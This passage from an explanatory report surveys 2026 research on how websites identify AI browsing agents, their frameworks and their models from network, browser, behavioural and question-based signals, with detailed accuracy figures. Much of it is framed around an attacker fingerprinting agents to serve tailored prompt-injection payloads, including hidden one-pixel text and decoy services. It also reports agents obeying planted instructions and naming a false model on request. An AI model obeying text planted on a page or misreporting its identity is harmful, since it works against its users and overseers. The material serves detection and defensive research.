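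Some agents enter text in distinctive ways that don't depend on timing. Browser Use clears each field before writing in it, so it produced about twice as many "change" events on the flight form as other agents did. Skyvern repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning. ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V even when its browser identified the system as a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

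How an agent scrolls depends partly on how it reads the page. Skyvern and Manus jumped straight to an element, often landing at the same positions on every run, which suggests that they used the page's code. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in separate bursts, as an agent working from screenshots would. Browser Use did both. People scrolled continuously, and for longer than most agents.

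The clearest difference between agents and people is how they move the mouse. All seven agents made the pointer jump to the place they clicked, so the page received one movement event there, immediately followed by the click. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, describe Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as moving the mouse from one click to the next. The two accounts may be compatible, since MARK measures the total length of the pointer's path, and a jump adds as much length as a slow movement.

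*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing movement to Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code. A physical mouse produces a stream of small movements and wheel turns, and Playwright does not. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating Chrome through Playwright. The rate of mouse events and the share of clicks with no movement leading up to them were enough to catch every agent session in their tests. However, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while the agents read pages and filled in forms, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

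Many frameworks control the browser through Playwright or a similar tool, so this signal is better at separating agents from people than at separating one framework from another. It also doesn't prove that a language model is present. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use Browser Use to pose as an agent. A site could therefore identify the framework correctly and still serve its hostile text to a program with no language model.

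Typing habits are also specific to a product and version. Claude for Chrome normally inserted text directly, but the Claude computer-use agent in the MARK experiment typed one character at a time. Skyvern pressed keys in Wang and colleagues' tests, but Kang and colleagues recorded almost no key presses from it.

A site can also provoke behaviour that reveals the framework. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hacking agents, using measures such as slow responses to learn how long each framework would wait. It identified the correct framework out of four in 92% of runs.

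### How accurate are the combined signals?

Each study trained a classifier on some of its recorded visits and tested it on others. The table gives the F1 scores averaged over the classes. A dash means the study did not test that group of signals separately.

| Signals | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | – | 0.540 |
| TLS (with HTTP/2 in MARK) | 0.744 | – | 0.415 |
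| Headers | 0.790 | – | – |
| Timing of requests | 0.852 | – | – |
| Browser properties | – | 0.822 | 0.931 |
| Behaviour | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| All signals in the study | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the agents and features differ. For example, Fayolle and colleagues included some headers among the browser properties. They reached 99.3% accuracy with all signals combined, without recording how the agents typed or clicked.

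In MARK, the classifier told Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT apart perfectly using their behaviour. With only connection data or only headers, it did poorly on Claude and ChatGPT and never correctly identified Gemini (F1 score of zero in both cases).

MARK uses a quite simple classifier, in which 200 decision trees vote on each visit. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers trained it on 29 runs of every agent and tested it on the one left out. The perfect score covers 210 visits, 180 by agents and 30 by people. It excludes conventional crawlers, which the system also recognised well, because they run no scripts and so leave no behaviour to record. Even if the visits were independent, a perfect score on 210 of them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.4%.

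A larger problem is that the classifier could learn real differences in how agents respond to a particular set of puzzles, which a shop or a news site would not have. Its 108 behavioural features include which test pages a visitor opened and how much activity took place on each. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern all skipped the last test in every run, while AutoGen and Browser Use did not. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer.

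The human comparison is also weak for connection data. To protect the volunteers' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use the research team's laptop, so the classifier could have recognised people partly by that machine. The researchers tried to rule this out by removing features that might identify the machine or network. The TLS score fell from 0.744 to 0.711 and the header score from 0.790 to 0.741, while the combined score stayed at 1.000. But their list of removed features does not include the cipher order, which they had linked to the host machine.

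The honey-site study raises a similar concern. Its human visits came from the researchers using two Linux laptops, and its training and test sets were random portions of visits from the same machines. A new visitor with a different computer would be harder to classify. The FP-Agent study had the most varied human data, because its 56 students used their own computers. Its test set contained about 1,500 recordings, but these repeated the three tasks in the training set, and the behavioural score fell sharply when Wang and colleagues tested a task they had left out of training.

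All three classifiers also had to choose from a fixed list of known visitors, so they would label an unfamiliar agent as a familiar one. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that agents behaved differently from each other under the same conditions in 2026, but much weaker evidence that a site could identify an arbitrary visitor.

### What a site knows after a few requests

Fayolle and colleagues found that the network address and TLS handshake, which a site has before it sends any page, together identified agents with 80.6% accuracy. They identified hosted agents perfectly, and the errors were all among local agents. On this evidence, an attacker could choose a page for ChatGPT Agent immediately, but would need more information to tell OpenClaw from Claude for Chrome.

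Kang and colleagues tested how quickly MARK's score rose as requests came in. After three requests, which a browser can send while loading a single page, the combined score passed 0.60. Headers and connection data contributed most at first, and behaviour became more useful as the visitor clicked and typed. Request timing scored 0.852 over a whole visit but only about 0.30 after the first few requests, because a site needs many requests to judge an agent's pace.

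A score of 0.60 is far better than guessing whether a visitor is a person or one of six agents, but an attacker who relied on it would often choose the wrong payload. A harmless first page would give the attacker more information about the visitor. The researchers suggest that site owners use the same kind of page as a gate in front of content they want to protect.

### Do existing defences recognise these agents?

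Many websites already run software that tries to keep bots out. Fayolle and colleagues tested seven defences. Two were very simple: a robots.txt file, which asks bots to stay away, and a filter on the User-Agent header. Anubis makes the browser solve a small computing puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors in the background, and Prosopo is a CAPTCHA that may require a click. Cloudflare's Turnstile inspects the browser, and the last defence combined two other Cloudflare controls, Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots.

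| Agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None |
| Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 | None |
| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | Prosopo |
| ChatGPT Agent | Turnstile |
| Browser Use | Prosopo |
| Browser Use in stealth mode | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Cloudflare's bot controls |
| Skyvern | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo (timed out) |
| Crawl4AI | Prosopo, Cloudflare's bot controls |
| Crawl4AI in stealth mode | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Turnstile |

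The robots.txt file, the name filter and Anubis stopped none of the agents. Overall, agents did worse in stealth mode. Browser Use did worse because its stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with poor reputations, while its normal hosted service used residential proxies.

Blocking an agent and recognising it are separate outcomes. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo puzzle in 20 attempts, citing its own rules against getting around such checks, and the researchers counted a refusal as a block. OpenClaw passed every defence, but the researchers' classifier could still tell it apart from the other tools using data from the same visits.

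Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. They switched on AI Crawl Control, which blocks chosen bots, and Block AI Bots, then repeated the three tasks. Only Manus failed to complete them. Cloudflare blocked some requests under the names ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User. The ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User requests came from the companies' servers, while Claude for Chrome and Comet kept working from the local machine. ChatGPT Agent also finished its tasks.

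Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think it was blocked because it identified itself. That fits Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, which defines a verified bot as one that identifies itself honestly and does not abuse the trust it has earned.

FP-Agent detected all seven, but the comparison heavily favours it. Wang and colleagues had trained their classifier on hundreds of recordings of each agent doing the same tasks on the same site, whereas Cloudflare's free controls have to work on millions of sites and mainly target crawlers. A false alarm also makes a Cloudflare customer lose a real visitor, but has no consequences for the researchers.

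Defences may also miss agents because many sort visitors only into people and bots. Choudhary and colleagues trained two detectors of this type, which labelled 39.1% and 34.5% of agent sessions as human. Adding "agent" as a third category removed this error in their data. Some commercial services now have such a category. Fingerprint, a company that sells visitor identification, says in its documentation that Meta Muse, Instinct and Grok Bot leave most or all of their traffic unsigned and that its script recognises them from browser signals.

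## Can a site tell which language model is in control?

Most traits that reveal an agent's framework, such as its headers and the way it types, stay the same when the user switches models. To identify the model, a site has to rely on the model's decisions, such as where to click and when to scroll, and on how long each one takes. The site never receives the model's reasoning or the agent's answer to the user.

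A site can try to identify the model by watching how the agent works, or by putting questions on the page and studying the answers. Researchers have tested the first method on browsing agents, but the second mostly on other kinds of software.

### Fourteen models in one framework

Lugoloobi and colleagues gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, for a total of 14,700 visits. The 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES task sets each contain 300 questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages. In WebShop (300 tasks) and DeepShop (150), the agent must find a product on Amazon that fits a description and leave it in the shopping cart.

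Five of the 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran on outside services. The researchers ran the other nine, all open-weight, on their own server. Every model worked through Midscene.js, a framework that relies on screenshots. Each visit started with a fresh browser and the same window size, so any consistent differences had to come from the model or the machines running it.

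A script added to each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, page changes and moves into text fields, with times in milliseconds. The researchers used no headers or network data. They reduced each recording to 41 numbers, called features, and trained classifiers on half of the tasks. They used about a quarter of the tasks for tuning and the rest for testing.

### From clicks to features

An invented visit shows how the features work. An agent looks up a city on Wikipedia, and the script records ten events (a real recording would also include moves into text fields and exits from pages):

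| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | Click on the search box, at x = 600, y = 100 |
| 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 | Four letter keys |
| 9.4 | Enter key |
| 10.0 | New page |
| 15.0 | Scroll |
| 20.0 | Click on a link, at x = 300, y = 500 |
| 21.0 | New page |

Ten events have nine intervals between them: 5.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 5.0, 5.0 and 1.0 seconds. These and the other details give features such as the following:

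| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Time of the first event | 4.0 s |
| Mean interval | 17.0 ÷ 9 | 1.9 s |
| Standard deviation of intervals | Spread around the mean | 2.2 s |
| Mean time between clicks | 20.0 − 4.0 | 16.0 s |
| Horizontal spread of clicks | Standard deviation of 600 and 300 | 150 pixels |
| Share of clicks on links | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Share of structural keys (Enter, Tab, arrows and so on) | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

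If a slower model made the same moves but took 12 seconds wherever this one took 5, the mean interval would rise to 4.2 seconds, its standard deviation to 5.5 and the time between clicks to 37. The click positions and the share of structural keys would stay the same. A model that clicked a search button instead of pressing Enter would add a click and lower the share of structural keys to zero. The classifier uses combinations of such differences that recur over many visits. Ten events would rarely be enough to identify a model.

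### How well the classifiers did

The table shows the macro-F1, which gives each of the 14 models equal weight. Guessing at random would score about 0.07.

| Classifier | 2WikiMultiHop | FRAMES | WebShop | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression (L2) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
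| Logistic regression (lasso) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A random forest combines the votes of trees built separately. The LSTM is a neural network that uses the features and also processes the events in order. The two forms of logistic regression add up weighted features.

The abstract of *Known By Their Actions* gives a much higher figure, "up to 96% F1", which is the score for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHop. The introduction calls it a macro-F1, but the macro-F1 for those tasks was 0.79.

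Scores for the best-known commercial models were mostly lower. XGBoost's F1 score ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.59 to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.92 for GPT-5.4, depending on the task set. The lowest score was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop.

A model's ability had little to do with how easily it could be identified. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the 75 FRAMES test questions correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered only two correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.90. However, an attacker would gain little from identifying UI-TARS, because nobody would use a model that inaccurate for the job.

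The score also depends on how many models the classifier chooses from. With only two candidates, XGBoost reached 0.97 on 2WikiMultiHop and 0.96 on WebShop. With all 14, it reached 0.78 and 0.74. Grouping the models into ten families raised the average score by only one to three percentage points, which suggests most mistakes were between models from different families. The two Qwen3-VL models were an exception. On FRAMES, the classifier scored 0.80 and 0.81 when identifying them separately, but 0.95 when identifying them as a family.

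### What carries the signal

Timing contributed most to the classifier's predictions. Lugoloobi and colleagues ranked the features for 2WikiMultiHop by their SHAP values, which measure how much each feature moves the predictions. The top features included the standard deviation of the intervals between events, the mean time between clicks and the time to the first action. Click positions and key use mattered less, although the classifier relied on them more after the researchers added random delays and retrained it.

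The page can measure only the total length of each pause, which covers a full cycle of the agent's loop and depends on the server as well as the model. To check how much the server software mattered, the researchers ran three open-weight models under two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on visits under one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on visits under the other, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Without the timing features, it still scored 0.70 to 0.73.

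The classifier was therefore doing more than recognising the serving software. But the researchers did not vary the graphics processor type or the server location. Different companies can host the same open-weight model at different speeds, so an attacker's recordings may not match the timing of agents that visit later.

The results for Qwen3.5-27B are another reason for caution. It scored 0.91 on 2WikiMultiHop and 0.97 on FRAMES when the training and test visits came from the same task set. When the researchers trained on one set and tested on the other, it scored 0.02 or less, even though both sets consist of questions about Wikipedia. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 0.71 and 0.82 in that second test. A model's browsing habits are unlikely to change so completely between two similar tasks. A difference in server load or settings between the two recordings could more easily explain the drop.

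Across all 14 models, a classifier trained on one task set and tested on the other from the same site had a macro-F1 of 0.41 to 0.56. Training on both sets brought the score back to between 0.71 and 0.81. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored only 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. An attacker would therefore want recordings of agents doing a variety of tasks on the site where the trap will be, which is practical for someone who owns the site and can send agents to it in advance.

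### The same models in another framework

Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Browser Use, which gave the model the page's code as well as screenshots. They ran six of the models on 2WikiMultiHop and WebShop. Each cell below gives the macro-F1 for 2WikiMultiHop and then for WebShop. With six models, guessing would score about 0.17.

| Framework in training | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
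|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.10, 0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10, 0.21 | 0.80, 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.74 |

Classifiers trained and tested on the same framework worked about equally well for both frameworks, but a classifier trained on one was close to useless on the other. Training on both recovered most of the lost performance, with scores from 0.74 to 0.81.

A framework can change what a site can learn about the model from a click. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that when an agent reads a page as text, it receives a label for each element. The model names a label and the framework performs the click, so the exact click position may reflect only the framework's code. An agent that works from screenshots, as in Midscene.js, has to choose the coordinates itself, so the position can reflect the model's choice. Frameworks also differ in the actions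 they offer and in the work they do between actions, which changes the pauses.

The classifier therefore learns to recognise a pairing of model and framework, such as GPT-5.4 operating through Midscene.js. Even changing the agent's instructions weakened the classifier until the researchers retrained it. The pooled result does not show that training on two frameworks would help with a third, because the researchers tested only the two they had trained on.

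This gives the attacker more to prepare, but the work isn't necessarily difficult. Fourteen models in ten frameworks would make 140 pairings. Recording the original 14 took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for externally hosted models, and training a classifier on one task set took about three seconds. An attacker could also identify the framework first, from the connection and browser signals described earlier, and then use a classifier trained for that framework.

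### Questions for a chatbot

An agent's ordinary actions reveal little about its model at a time, and well-chosen questions can reveal more. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, showed that eight queries could identify the model behind a chat application. They looked for queries that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers consistently, whatever instructions and settings the application uses. Let v and v′ be two models, s and s′ two application set-ups, and d a measure of the distance between two answers. A good query q makes

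E[d(v(q), v′(q))] large and E[d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q)))] small,

where E is the average over pairs of models or set-ups.

Useful queries included questions about who created the model, harmful requests and sentences that mixed several languages. Harmful requests work because models word their refusals differently. Even false answers can help separate models from the same family. Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi.

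Pasquini and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a model from its answers. They tested it on 42 model versions in simulated applications, with instructions and settings that were not in the training data. LLMmap was right 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% with three. A second version can identify a new model without retraining, once an entry for that model is added to its database. It scored 91% on models from its training data and 81% on models added only through database entries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

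LLMmap has to send text to a model and read the reply, and a chatbot allows both. A web page can place text in front of an agent's model, but it can't read the reply, which goes to the agent's framework. Zychlinski proposed that a hostile site could use LLMmap-style queries on agents, but did not test the idea. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues say LLMmap cannot work for an observer who sees only the effects of an agent's actions. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies models from the tool calls agents make in response to direct probes. This method suits an auditor who can give the agent tasks and record its tool calls, which an ordinary website cannot do.

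### Questions that look like a verification step

A page can observe the options an agent selects, the text it types and the addresses it requests, so it can get the agent to answer a question by making the answer a step in the user's task. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) puts multiple-choice questions where an online service might otherwise put a CAPTCHA. The questions ask for a preference, such as choosing one African animal from a list of six. The table shows how four models answered that question in 20 attempts each (none chose the buffalo or the rhino).

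| Model | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The wording of the question matters. When asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion every time, so a site could not tell them apart by their answers.

CAPTA uses these counts to estimate the probability that each model gives each answer. It adds 1 to every count so that no probability is zero. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the giraffe from six options all 20 times, so its estimated probability of choosing it is (20 + 1) ÷ (20 + 6), or 0.81. Claude Sonnet 5's is 3 ÷ 26, or 0.12, and Kimi K2.6's is 1 ÷ 26, or 0.04. The giraffe is therefore 7 times as likely to be chosen by GPT-5.6-Luna as by Claude Sonnet 5, and 21 times as likely as by Kimi K2.6. To identify an unknown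 agent, CAPTA multiplies each model's probabilities of giving the agent's answers and picks the model with the highest product.

With ten questions, Yan and colleagues identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials. The hardest model to identify took 21 questions to reach 99%. Preparing the questions and reference answers cost an estimated $485, and adding a model cost between $4.50 and $17.

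They then tested seven models in each of four agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), which had to fetch a weather report. Accuracy averaged 94.1% after one round of ten questions and 99.7% after three rounds. The same reference answers worked for all four agents, whereas the classifiers trained on clicks and pauses had failed in a new framework. The context still had some effect. In OpenClaw, which adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 67.1% after one round but 96.5% after three.

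These agents called the weather service through software tools rather than a browser. The researchers had also packaged the service as an add-on that told the agent to expect a verification step. Every agent complied, but some needed their user's approval first when they contacted the service directly. A browsing agent might refuse, as Claude for Chrome did with the Prosopo puzzle. But browsing agents perform actions like choosing an option in a form, so the method would probably work on some of them.

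### Asking an agent for its model's name

The simplest method is to ask the agent which model it uses, but models often get the answer wrong. Yan and colleagues asked each of 25 models ten times, and 20 of the 250 replies gave the exact name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" all ten times. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a different developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), the models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

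A service can get more accurate answers by requiring an agent to name its model before granting access. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that offered hacking agents valuable credentials or access, but first required the model's name in a set format. The services could reject a placeholder or the name of a retired model and ask again. The first plausible name an agent gave was correct in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the service, across 15 models. An agent may be able to find the name in its framework's settings, which would help explain why these results are so much better than those from asking a model alone.

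The declarations included at least one false name in 32% of runs. They are also easy to fake. When the researchers told agents to give a particular false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. Two of the services also collected writing samples, such as a change record or a risk assessment. Using only the writing, the researchers' classifier identified the right model in 45% of runs on one service and 54% on the other.

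In April 2026, Martin Monperrus tried asking AI agents for their names on a public website. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes pages containing one of three hidden prompts, in white text one pixel high. Each prompt told visiting agents to request a particular address and include a code identifying the prompt and the agent's own name. A request with both would count as full confirmation that an agent had followed the instruction.

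Over 11 days, the site logged 48 requests from outside visitors. None included both the prompt's code and a real name. Eleven included the code but no real name, although another table in the same write-up lists ten. One included the name "claude" but no code.

| Result | Requests, of 48 |
|---|---|
| Code and real name | 0 |
| Code only | 11 (or 10) |
| Real name only | 1 |

Most of the identifiable visitors were crawlers. Four of the requests with a code came from OpenAI's GPTBot, which left the name blank or sent the placeholder unchanged. The write-up counts these requests as following the instruction, but a crawler that visits every address it finds on a page would send the same requests without a model reading the text. The write-up gives that explanation for several requests from Bytespider, ByteDance's crawler.

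The request with "claude" came from a visitor using the name of Baidu's crawler, Baiduspider. The write-up suggests that Claude may be the underlying model, but the request is weak evidence of this, because any client can send Baiduspider's name and models from other developers sometimes produce text naming Anthropic as their developer. Few, if any, of the visitors were clearly browsing agents, so the count of zero is little evidence about whether a browsing agent would have answered. The experiment ended when someone reported the hidden text to the site's hosting provider as a policy violation.

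## Does identification work outside the laboratory and at scale?

None of the agent classifiers described above has had to sort the ordinary traffic of a public website. Real visits may be shorter than the recorded ones, may involve unfamiliar products, and come mostly from people or conventional bots. Some experiments changed one of these conditions at a time, and security companies have published reports on their customers' traffic. Together they suggest a different answer for each level of identification and each kind of visitor:

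| Question | Fetcher | Browsing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or person? | Usually, from the first request | Probably, once it clicks or types, but the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is unknown |
| Which framework or product? | Yes, if it sends its real name from a published address | Often for hosted products, less reliably for local ones on unfamiliar computers |
| Which model? | No, beyond a guess based on the company | Only after dozens of recorded events, with training data from the same site and framework |

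### One request from a fetcher

A fetcher may make a single request and run no scripts, so the site sees only its network address, TLS handshake and headers. These are usually enough to show that the visitor isn't a browser. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) points out that many lightweight scrapers use different TLS libraries from browsers. A scraper that sends Chrome's name in its headers can therefore still have a handshake that doesn't match Chrome's.

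Kang and colleagues tested three conventional crawlers (Scrapy, Heritrix and Nutch) alongside their agents. The classifier identified all three perfectly from either the TLS handshake or the headers alone. None used HTTP/2, and each produced the same one or two TLS fingerprints in all 30 runs. AI fetchers can probably be identified in the same way, since Fayolle and colleagues found that chat assistants typically send simple requests similar to cURL's.

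But a handshake identifies only the software library that made the connection, and many programs share the same library. A price-comparison script and a fetcher working for a language model can have identical handshakes. To learn which company sent the fetcher, a site has to read the name it declares and check its address against that company's published list. The request contains no clicks or pauses that could reveal the model, so the company's name is the only clue to which model is behind it.

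### How long a site has to watch a browsing agent

A browsing agent gives a site more to observe, but only as the visit goes on. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their model classifier on complete visits, then tested it on only the first part of each new visit. The table shows average scores across their four task sets, where guessing would score about 0.07.

| Events observed | Macro-F1 | Models with an F1 score of at least 0.5, of 14 |
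|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13.0 |
| Whole visit | 0.75 | 13.8 |

Each key press counts as an event, so an agent that types a 20-letter search uses up 20 events on a single action. This may be why the score barely improved between 10 and 20 events. After 50 events, the macro-F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.77 depending on the task set.

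An attacker who waited for 100 events would get nearly all the accuracy available, but might miss agents that finished their task sooner. Waiting matters less if the attacker wants to identify only one distinctive model. After ten events, the easiest model to recognise had an F1 score of 0.81 on average.

Wang and colleagues tested how many seconds of observation FP-Agent needs to identify a product. They gave it the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then the first 10, and so on up to 180, counting from the visitor's first action. With browser properties alone, FP-Agent scored 0.82 at every point, because those properties are available as soon as a script runs. Its score levelled off after about one minute when it used both properties and behaviour, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site that relied only on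 behaviour would often reach its best accuracy as the agent was leaving.

Telling agents from people could be much quicker, and the first click might be enough, since all seven agents in that study made the pointer jump to its target. But a tap on a phone produces a similar sequence of events, because mobile browsers generate mouse events for pages that expect them. A site would also have to check for touch events to avoid flagging many phone users as agents.

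### A new task or a new site

To find out how much FP-Agent depended on its training tasks, Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task left out of training | Behaviour alone | Behaviour and browser properties |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Booking a flight | 0.63 | 0.97 |

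Behaviour alone had scored 0.999 when the training data included all three tasks. The drop is understandable because the tasks call for different actions. Booking a flight requires filling in a long form with date pickers and drop-down menus, while a forum reply is one long piece of text.

The combined scores come from tests on new tasks but familiar machines. Wang and colleagues ran the local agents on the same three computers throughout, so the browser properties in the test data matched those in the training data. On another user's laptop, a local agent such as Claude for Chrome would mostly have that laptop's properties, and the classifier would have to depend more on behaviour. The combined scores are therefore probably too high for local agents. They are more realistic for hosted products, which run on their providers' machines.

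Recognising the model is even harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier did much worse on a new task at the same site, and worse still on a different site. On new tasks at the same site, its scores were only 0.27 to 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.17 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4.

Recording agents in advance solves this for a single site, but not for an advertising network whose script runs on thousands of sites. Training on a wide range of sites might produce a classifier that works on new ones, but the experiment covered only Wikipedia and Amazon.

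### Visitors the classifier has never met

The scores so far are for a closed set of known visitors. A real site also gets unknown visitors, so an attacker who trusted the classifier would sometimes serve them a payload meant for a different agent.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their classifier could at least detect that a model was new. They removed one model from the training data, retrained the classifier, and checked whether it could separate that model's visits from those of the other 13, then repeated this for each model. They measured the separation by AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen visit by the unknown model as less familiar than a randomly chosen visit by a known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

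Most models scored above 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop. Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four task sets. A score below 0.5 means its visits tended to look more familiar than those of models in the training data, so the classifier would often, with some confidence, have mistaken it for another model.

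The researchers suggest that a site could treat an "unknown" result as a signal to collect recordings of new models. But the AUROC is near 0.60, so many of those signals would be false.

There is no comparable test for products. Wang and colleagues expect some of the differences between agents and people to carry over to new products, which is plausible because many frameworks control the browser through similar tools.

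### When most visitors are people

How far a site can trust a detector's alarms depends on how common agents are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits, 1,000 of them from agents and the rest from people. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of each group would flag 990 visits from agents and 990 from people, so half of its alarms would be false.

More generally, if p is the share of visits that come from agents, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are really agents is

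ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this formula with the sensitivity fixed at 99%.

| Agents' share of visits | Alarms that are agents, with 1% false alarms | With 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

The true share of traffic that comes from agents is uncertain, but public figures from 2025 suggest it was well below 1%. According to PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical*, the security company HUMAN found that agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for real-time scrapers. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots made 8.7% of web page requests in 2025. Multiplying 1.7% by 8.7% gives agents a share of about 0.15%, and at that level they would cause only 13% of the example detector's alarms.

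Other figures give a much lower estimate. Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, put AI bots at 1% to 1.5% of all bot traffic in US commerce. If bots make up 30% to 50% of web traffic, the range Fayolle and colleagues cite, and agents are again 1.7% of AI bot traffic, then agents account for around 0.01% of all web traffic.

These calculations are crude. The companies have different customers and definitions, and they mostly count requests, while the example counts visits. Agent use has probably grown since then. TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* gives a larger and newer figure of 7.9 billion AI agent requests, which the security company DataDome recorded in January and February 2026. This figure doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because DataDome's discussion of agents also covers crawlers and fetchers such as PerplexityBot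 and ChatGPT-User.

The laboratory studies were also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. MARK made no mistakes on its 30 human visits, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 9%. FP-Agent's test data contained about 109 human recordings, and a perfect score on them is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.7%. If agents made up 1% of visits, people would set off nearly three-quarters of the alarms at that rate. The real uncertainty is greater because the recordings weren't independent: they came from only 56 students.

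Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent human visits with no false alarms. Choudhary and colleagues had more than 14,000 human sessions, which would be enough if those people had been browsing normally instead of solving CAPTCHAs.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

In the first example, a shop that blocked every flagged visitor would turn away 990 people to stop 990 agents, some of which might have been shopping for real customers. It could show flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead, but that would still annoy the 990 people, and some agents can solve CAPTCHAs.

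An attacker can tolerate far more false alarms. If the payload is hidden in the page's code, the 990 people mistaken for agents see an ordinary page and have no reason to complain, and the attacker still reaches 990 agents. False alarms become a risk to the attacker only if the text is in plain view, as it must be to reach agents that work from screenshots.

Even then, the attacker can require stronger evidence before serving the payload. If this lowered the sensitivity to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, the trap would reach 500 agents and about 10 people. That might be good enough for an attacker, but a shop that wanted to keep agents out would be letting half of them in.

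### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as browsers

Declared names would make agents easy to recognise if other software didn't use them too. GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026) describes automated scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while looking for passwords and access keys on badly configured servers. Between July 28 and August 23, 2026, requests using six of the names came from the same 824 addresses. *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the volumes for the six names differed by no more than 0.2%, which suggests that a single program was cycling through a list.

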